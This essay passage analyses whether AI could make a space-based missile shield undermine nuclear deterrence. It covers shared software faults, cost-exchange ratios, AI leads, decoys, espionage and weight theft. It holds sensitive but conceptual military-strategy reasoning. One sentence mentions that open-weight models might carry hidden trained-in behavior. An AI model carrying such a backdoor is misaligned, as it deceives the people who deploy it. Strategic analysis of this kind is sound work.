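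Software alone can reroute messages around a lost satellite within seconds, and AI might do this well when many links fail at once. Fast factories and launches help replace satellites in a war of attrition, but even a rocket waiting on its pad could not fill a gap in the few minutes that matter during a nuclear attack. Surviving satellites with spare propellant could spread out to even up the coverage, but this usually takes hours or days.

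### Do large numbers protect the shield?

A large constellation can tolerate satellites that fail independently of one another. If each of the 110 interceptors within reach has an independent 10 percent chance of failing, 11 fail on average, and the chance that more than 25 fail is less than one in 10,000. The builder can make up for such losses with a modest number of spares.

Spares don't help if the satellites fail for the same reason. If there is a 10 percent chance that one software fault stops every interceptor, then

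chance that the shield works = 0.9 × chance that enough interceptors avoid separate failures

Doubling the fleet brings the second number closer to 1, but the shield still fails at least one time in ten. The American Physical Society similarly points out that firing several interceptors at one warhead doesn't help if they share a design flaw.

A shared fault can disable a large satellite network. In July 2025 Starlink's service failed around the world for about two and a half hours, even though thousands of its satellites were healthy. SpaceX blamed the software that runs its core network. A missile defense with the same problem would be useless during the outage, and a rival that had caused the fault would know when to launch.

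The builder can lower this risk by running different software on each half of the fleet. If each version has an independent 10 percent chance of a fatal fault, the chance of losing the whole fleet falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. But there is still an 18 percent chance of losing half the fleet, so the builder needs about twice as many satellites for the remaining half to be enough.

The two versions may not be independent, either. In an experiment published in 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students separately write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent. Two programs written by the same AI model might share even more mistakes. AI can lower the cost of writing extra versions, but the builder would probably want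 different models to write them and different teams to test them.

Sending new software to every satellite overnight is one of the builder's best ways to counter new decoys, but it also spreads any mistake in that software to the whole fleet. Updating a tenth of the satellites first would catch many faults but leave the rest exposed to the decoys for longer.

Having many interceptors also doesn't protect the shield if they all depend on a few warning satellites or ground stations for targeting data, because the rival can attack those instead. Interceptors with their own sensors, like Brilliant Pebbles, avoid this problem but cost more.

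### After a first strike, or before the shield is finished

A builder that strikes first could destroy many of the rival's anti-satellite weapons along with its missiles. Large lasers, radars and fixed launch sites are hard to hide. Mobile weapons are harder to hit, and China may have put its low-orbit anti-satellite missiles on mobile launchers, according to a 2025 Secure World Foundation assessment reported by Space Odyssey Hub, a secondary source. But *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that the most feasible first strike comes without warning in peacetime, when mobile nuclear missiles are usually parked at their bases. Mobile anti-satellite weapons may be parked at theirs too. Any that survived would still need tracking data on the satellites, and the builder would have attacked the radars that provide it.

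A few surviving anti-satellite weapons could achieve more against a smaller shield. Suppose the first strike leaves 11 of Hami's 110 missiles. If the builder bought the full fleet, 110 interceptors are still in reach, and the rival has to disable 100 of them to get a single missile through. If the builder bought only enough satellites for the surviving missiles, about 2,700, then 11 interceptors are in reach and each one the rival disables lets a missile through. The smaller shield is much cheaper, but it depends on the first strike also destroying almost all of the rival's anti-satellite weapons.

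The rival can avoid the problem by attacking while the shield is still being deployed and the rival's own forces are intact. The American Physical Society warns that a state might attack or sabotage interceptors when they first reach orbit, to stop anyone from completing an effective system. Speed thought the most "logical" Soviet strategy might be to shoot down each satellite right after launch. He doubted that the United States could do much in reply, because it could not credibly threaten nuclear war while the Soviet deterrent still worked, and it probably had more to lose if the two sides began destroying each other's satellites.

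Both parts of that argument have changed since 1990. China had more than 1,500 payloads in orbit by mid-2026, according to the Space Force, and its military relies on them to find American ships, so it would lose far more in a war in space than the Soviet Union would have. Attrition has also become less attractive financially. One Falcon 9 launch of 24 interceptors costs the builder about $103 million, including the satellites, while a rival shooting them down one at a time with $10 million missiles would spend $240 million. At the lowest prices, the satellites would cost $4 million. The rival would need cheaper missiles, reusable lasers, or a way to hit the satellites while they are still close together after launch.

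The rival would also have to decide when to start attacking. Each launch would add less than 0.1 percent of the Hami fleet, so no single launch would justify the risk of war. The builder could say the shield was meant only for North Korea, and for a while that might be true. But the American Physical Society notes that interceptors covering North Korea would also threaten China's missiles, and that the builder could readily expand the system to cover Russia's. A five-year build-up would give the rival time to watch the fleet grow, issue warnings and prepare an attack. If AI cut the build-up to one year, the rival would have only months to decide whether to start shooting at satellites in peacetime.

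## What happens when one side has better AI

A builder with better AI than its rival could speed up its shield while the rival develops countermeasures at nearly the old pace. In the earlier invented example, AI cuts the time to finish the shield from ten years to 4.1, and a rival with the same AI has its countermeasures ready after 2.8 years. A rival with no AI needs five years, so the builder's shield works for about ten months before the rival can counter it.

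Even weak AI could close that gap. The rival would finish at the same time as the builder if AI made its design, testing and production a third faster. But if the builder's factories sped up tenfold instead of twofold, the rival's work would have to go about 5.5 times as fast to keep up.

### The case for the leader

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two kinds of advantage that AI might give a state. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue its opponents in most conflicts but leave their nuclear deterrents working. A "strategic monopoly" would make those deterrents ineffective too. The paper lists a missile defense that removes a rival's ability to strike back among the weapons that could possibly lead to a monopoly.

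They expect superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to speed up all military innovation at once, so their argument does not depend on that one weapon. Even if a rival learned to beat the interceptors, the builder might by then also be able to track its submarines and mobile launchers. They suggest that the only state with superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. But unlike the Aztecs, a nuclear-armed rival would start with a way to destroy its opponent's cities.

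In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. The AI leader's costs would fall while its rival's stayed the same, so the cost-exchange ratio would shift against the rival. If the leader's interceptors cost $100,000 each and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, it would make sense for the leader to build more interceptors.

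His evidence comes from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. Most of that is office work. The remaining 31 to 51 percent pays for materials, parts and the labor of building and launching rockets.

If AI did all the research and office work for free, costs would therefore fall by about half to two-thirds. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting the remaining costs by 68 to 80 percent. Pimpale gives some reasons to expect large cuts there. Part of the remaining spending pays engineers, and suppliers' prices include their own research and testing. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine its orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

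At the Chinese silo field at Hami, the builder pays 8.9 times as much to stop an added missile as the rival pays to build it. If the builder's costs fell tenfold and the rival's stayed the same, that ratio would drop to 0.89, just low enough to favor the builder. Over 20 years, with replacement satellites, it would still be 3.6. If weaker AI also halved the rival's costs, the two ratios would be 1.8 and 7.1. The result therefore depends heavily on Pimpale's assumption that the rival's costs don't fall at all. He justifies it by saying that the rival lacks the AI advantage, but a state with the second-best AI could still use it to cut costs.

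Pimpale also wrote *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, which argues that a leader could produce counter-countermeasures faster than its rival could adapt. It puts the time from a sufficient AI lead to a usable first strike at two to five years. A simple model shows how faster adaptation helps. Suppose the rival takes time R to field a new countermeasure after the builder has beaten the last one, and the builder takes time B to beat the new one. Then

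share of the time the shield works = R ÷ (R + B)

If the builder takes a year to fix the shield and the rival takes a year to field each new countermeasure, the shield works half the time. If AI cuts the builder's time to three months, it works 80 percent of the time. But if the rival has its next countermeasure ready and needs only a month to field it, the share falls to 25 percent, even with the builder still at three months. Some fixes need new sensors in orbit, and replacing a whole fleet at the normal rate takes five years. If the builder takes that long and the rival takes a year, the shield works only 17 percent of the time.

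So the builder has to show that it can beat most countermeasures with software, and the rival has to show that it can force changes to the hardware. But the builder doesn't need a shield that works all the time. If it knew when the shield worked, it could make threats or attack then.

### The case against

In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon writes that a state without advanced AI could still launch missiles with unpredictable trajectories, add decoys and disconnect its nuclear command system from outside networks. Even if the shield stopped every missile, the state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the country that built it, as criminals already do with drugs. He notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. A nuclear weapon may be easier to find than a drone because nuclear material emits radiation, but the country with the shield would have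 to search a great many trucks, ships and containers.

Fearon also describes limits on what any AI could predict. If a general tosses a coin in a private room to choose a direction of attack, an AI can't know the result before the order goes out. AI also can't reliably forecast a war for which no real data exist. It can build better simulations, but nobody could easily tell whether their forecasts had improved.

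A third limit is the time it takes to turn ideas into weapons. Even if an AI produces a brilliant design, people still have to set up factories, make thousands of small decisions and reconcile organizations with different goals. Fearon expects a delay between idea and use in almost every case. This limit affects the builder more, since it has far more to produce.

He especially doubts that anyone could know the odds of success for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps. If 1,000 independent steps each work 99.9 percent of the time, the chance that all of them work is only 37 percent. A shield can tolerate some failures, because a second interceptor can make up for a miss. But a builder that thinks each step works 99.99 percent of the time would expect a 90 percent chance that all of them work, and it might have no way to learn which figure is right before a war.

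Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and national security, reach a similar conclusion in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025). They accept that AI could make interceptors lighter, cheaper and better at predicting trajectories and telling warheads from decoys. But they say missile defenses take years to develop, and rivals would respond with large salvos, attacks on the defenses and other ways of delivering weapons.

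Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that what matters most is how fast AI progress becomes a military advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. If those states adapt more slowly, a "window of vulnerability" opens. He and Lalwani think this could happen if AI improved extremely quickly or a government responded slowly. In the same interview, Lalwani cited Edward Geist's argument that AI could improve deception enough to offset better surveillance. Winter-Levy was less sure of Geist's stronger claim that some problems in sorting sensor data are too hard for any computer.

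The two camps partly disagree about how good the shield must be. Fearon asks whether AI could create a perfect or nearly perfect defense, while Pimpale considers a shield that has to stop only the weapons that survive a first strike. Winter-Levy describes a similar split among nuclear strategists. Many academics think that even a few surviving weapons deter an attack, while supporters of "damage limitation" see a large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. A shield that saved 18 of 20 cities would fall short of the defense Fearon asks about but could still affect a leader's decision.

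In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) contrast the fears of Hendrycks and colleagues with Fearon's argument but don't choose between them. They also mention the view that spies could make any lead short-lived. They find the effects of superintelligence very hard to predict, and suggest that people speculating about it might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. That comparison fits orbital interceptors less well than weapons nobody has thought of, because anyone can calculate how far interceptors reach and how many the builder needs. Rendall and colleagues also warn that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

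### How long a lead would have to last

The United States seems to lead China in AI by about seven months, though the order could easily reverse, according to *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also suggest a gap of months, since the best are Chinese and not far behind the strongest American models. These estimates are rough because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.

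Building the shield would take three to five years by the essay's estimate, or five to nine times as long as the lead. China would pass today's American level of AI long before a shield begun today was finished. A short lead could still matter, because the rival needs time to respond after it catches up. But if the rival reaches each level of AI seven months after the builder, the lead can delay its countermeasure by at most seven months, because it could always take the same steps it would have taken with equal AI, seven months later.

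A lead therefore changes who finishes first only if it is longer than the margin by which the rival would otherwise have won, which is 16 months in the example. The seven-month lag might not delay the rival at all. The rival spends the first 18 months noticing the shield and deciding what to do, so by the time it starts designing, it has the AI that the builder started with.

The leading country's advantage could grow. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes a flywheel in which better AI helps a country improve its AI faster. Suppose AI doubles the leader's pace of progress, and the rival reaches the same level seven months later and doubles its own pace. The gap in ability is then twice as large, because the leader makes twice as much progress in seven months, but the rival is still only seven months behind.

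The delay grows only if the rival gains less from the same AI. If, for example, the rival has fewer chips and its pace rises by half instead of doubling, it would be about 14 months behind after three years and 20 months behind after five. That delay could change the result in the example, but it is still shorter than the time needed to build the shield. Much faster progress would also shorten construction. If robots could build the fleet in six months, even today's lead would be long enough to finish it.

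A builder relying on its AI lead would have to show that the lead will grow to years or that construction time will shrink to months. Its rival would have to show that it has enough chips and skilled people to stay close behind. Delaney argues similarly in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the contest between the United States and China depends on the size of the gap, and that a country that reaches superintelligence a week early does not automatically dominate.

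The country with the best AI may not have the best factories. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* predicts that a longer AI race would favor China because of its industrial capacity. To build orbital missile defenses, China could combine that capacity with AI nearly as good as America's, while the United States would need its AI to make up for having fewer factories.

The rival can also sabotage the leader's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to do this when a project threatens their survival, with methods ranging from cyberattacks on training runs to strikes on data centers. Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that it would then respond with sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that sabotage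 or the threat of it delays AI by at least six months. Delaney's estimates are personal guesses, but a six-month delay that affected only the United States would erase most of a seven-month lead.

Even a long lead might go unused. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* puts the American monopoly on the atomic bomb at roughly four years, about seven times as long as the current AI lead. The United States did not use the bomb to disarm the Soviet Union in those years. Winter-Levy says this was partly because leaders did not want to start another war and thought the public would not tolerate such an attack.

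### Whether good countermeasures need the best AI

Winter-Levy says that many of a threatened state's options are "pretty low-tech". His clearest examples, such as nets over roads, fake launchers and faster trucks, protect missiles before launch. These help against a shield only indirectly, by leaving it more missiles to stop. The countermeasures that defeat the shield itself vary widely in how much AI they need.

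| Countermeasure | What the rival needs | What better AI could do for the builder |
|---|---|---|
| More missiles, with or without warheads | Factories, propellant and launch sites | Make interceptors cheaper |
| Matching balloons, some of them hiding warheads | Careful manufacturing and ground tests | Help design a sensor that measures something else, such as mass |
| Maneuvers chosen at random | Small rockets and a source of random numbers | Track the warheads and react faster |
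| Decoys designed to fool the builder's software | Good AI and a good guess at how the software works | Retrain the software and keep it secret |
| Cyberattacks on the satellites | AI close to the builder's, and a way in | Find and fix the flaws first |

The first three need little AI. The rival may need clever engineers to make its balloons match, but after that it doesn't need to keep up with the builder's AI.

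Where design matters, a larger search has diminishing returns. Suppose the quality of the decoys that the rival's AI proposes follows a bell curve. The best of 1,000 designs would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9, so a search a thousand times as large finds a decoy only about 50 percent further above the average. Besides searching through more designs, better AI could also propose better ones from the start.

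Weak AI could still hurt a rival by making it harder to tell whether its decoys work against the builder's newest sensors. If the builder used AI to invent a laser that tells balloons apart by their mass, a rival that didn't understand the laser might keep relying on balloons that no longer protected its warheads. The rival could protect itself by using several unrelated countermeasures at once, so that one invention couldn't defeat them all.

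Russia is the hardest case. In the longer essay, Pimpale describes it as having no significant AI industry and expects it to avoid relying on foreign companies' AI for military work. It would instead use open-weight models, which Pimpale expects to be several years behind the frontier by the 2030s, a much longer gap than today's. Russia could run these models offline on its own computers, though it might worry that their developers had trained hidden behavior into them.

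The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time, which it can use well only if it has its own AI. It argues that the United States probably could not neutralize China's deterrent, because China would keep using AI to strengthen it. It predicts that Russia would fall behind economically until it became vulnerable to political collapse, which could happen without any missile shield and might take decades.

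To settle the question in its favor, the rival would need a countermeasure that it can make with AI a few years old and that still works after the builder has studied it. Matching balloons come closest. To settle it the other way, the builder would need a practical sensor that defeats these balloons and that the rival can't cheaply fool again.

### Stolen models and stolen designs

Spies could erase an AI lead with a single theft, because an AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and whoever copies the file has the model. Delaney thinks China might still be able to steal poorly protected weights well into a period of very fast progress. Secrets also leak when people change jobs. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* suggests that these leaks explain why the leading companies have similar abilities, and that fewer secrets could leak if governments treated AI as a matter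 of national security.

A stolen model still needs chips to run on, and Delaney warns that China's shortage of computing power might keep it behind even with the same models as the United States. The shortage would hurt a rival less if it wanted only countermeasures. Suppose the country building the defense can run a million copies of a model and the rival, with a tenth of the chips, can run 100,000. If designing decoys takes 10,000 copies, the rival has more than enough. The shortage would matter more if the rival also needed those chips to improve its AI, run its factories and defend its networks.

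Theft can shrink a lead in weapons, as it did with the atomic bomb. Soviet spies inside the American bomb project passed on detailed information about the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. The stolen information saved the Soviet Union design time, but the country still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Similarly, a rival that stole the plans for an orbital shield would still need rockets and factories to build its own.

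But the rival could use the plans to defeat the shield much sooner. They would show which wavelengths the sensors detect, how fast the interceptors accelerate and perhaps how the software chooses targets. The rival could then test its decoys against a copy of the real software. A program with thousands of satellites also involves many companies and employees, so the rival could try to get the plans from many sources.

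The builder can steal too, and designs of the rival's real decoys would be especially useful for training the builder's software. A decoy program might involve only a few hundred people, which makes it easier to protect but also means that one good spy could reveal most of it. The rival could also plant false designs. Winter-Levy and Lalwani suggest that states could use AI to feed false information into channels that American intelligence monitors.

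Better AI might help the builder steal secrets and protect its own. Fearon thinks a military that could find every intrusion into its own networks while disabling the enemy's could become much stronger, at least for a while. If both sides can break into each other's networks, he expects each to lose confidence in its own complex operations, because a failure might be an accident or the enemy's work. Running a shield is a very complex operation, so this doubt would affect the builder more.

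The builder would therefore have to show that it can keep its AI models and shield designs secret throughout the years of construction. The rival would have to show that it can turn what it steals into working countermeasures before the builder discovers the theft and changes the design.

### What each side can see

Rivals can see a fleet of interceptors being built, but a state can prepare decoys inside ordinary buildings and store them under a missile's nose cone. Winter-Levy thinks that large physical projects, including missile defenses, would give rivals more time to respond because such projects are visible.

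He contrasts such projects with software. If AI suddenly improved the way the United States processes intelligence it already collects, other states might not notice. A shield combines both, so a rival can count the satellites without being able to see how good their software is.

Suppose a builder has 200 midcourse interceptors within reach of an attack, each with an 80 percent chance of hitting its target, and the rival releases 100 warheads and 900 decoys. The builder's software flags 90 percent of the warheads and 20 percent of the decoys, or 270 objects in all. The builder has too few interceptors for all of them, so it destroys about 53 warheads on average. If better AI lets the software flag 99 percent of the warheads and only 2 percent of the decoys, it flags 117 objects. The builder then has 83 interceptors left for second shots and destroys about 90 warheads on average. The rival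 sees no difference because the number of satellites has not changed.

The builder's best plan might therefore be to launch a fleet that looks too small to threaten the rival and improve it later through software. The rival could assume the software is already excellent, but it might then spend a lot on countermeasures it doesn't need. The builder's plan works only if its estimate of 99 percent is right, and the builder can't test that estimate against decoys it has never seen.

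A country might also follow its rival's AI progress closely and still misjudge what that AI could do. Delaney expects China to track American AI closely through espionage, but notes that many influential people there doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

Secrecy also causes trouble for the rival. A decoy that the builder doesn't know about can't deter it from attacking, even if the decoy would defeat the shield. The rival has to reveal enough to convince the builder that it can defeat the shield, but not enough for the builder to find a way to stop it. It could show one kind of decoy in a test and keep others hidden, or simply say that it has them.

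An unproved claim to have a countermeasure may be enough to deter the shield's builder. If the builder sees a 10 percent chance that the rival has a hidden countermeasure that would let 50 warheads through, it has to expect an average of five warheads to reach their targets, even if the shield would otherwise stop everything. To persuade its leaders to take the risk, the builder would have to show them that no such countermeasure exists, which is very hard, whereas the rival only has to make its claim believable.

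*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* compares building a missile shield openly with building it in secret. If the rival can see that it has no hope of retaliating, it might give in without a war, but it also has time to work on countermeasures. A secret shield avoids that response, but the builder can't use it to threaten anyone, so it would have to fight a nuclear war to benefit.

### Who makes the last change before a war

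Faster adaptation helps the builder only against countermeasures it has seen. If the rival first uses a new decoy in a real attack, the builder has about 20 minutes to understand it. AI might learn something in that time, for example from what happens when the first interceptors hit. But the builder would have to fire many of its interceptors before the AI had learned much, and it would have no time to change the hardware.

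The rival could also prepare several settings for the same decoys and choose one at random just before launch. Suppose that in setting A the decoys have heaters that make them look like warheads, and in setting B the warheads have covers that make them look like decoys. The builder can tune its software for either setting, and it stops 95 percent of the warheads if it guesses right and 50 percent if it guesses wrong. If the rival is equally likely to choose either setting, the builder stops an average of 72.5 percent whichever one it tunes for.

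Of 30 incoming warheads, one or two would get through if the builder had guessed the setting right, and 15 would if it had guessed wrong. Faster AI before the war doesn't improve the builder's chances of guessing right, because no AI can predict the coin flip. The builder needs software that recognizes the setting during the attack or works well against both. It would also have to show that the software can handle settings it has not encountered before. The rival has to show that it can switch settings reliably, since a heater that fails or a cover that doesn't open could reveal its warheads.

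A builder planning a surprise attack has one clear advantage because it chooses the day. It can strike just after a software update, before the rival has time to refit its missiles. The rival can reduce the danger by storing several kinds of decoy on each missile in advance, though this displaces some payload, and choosing among them after the attack begins.
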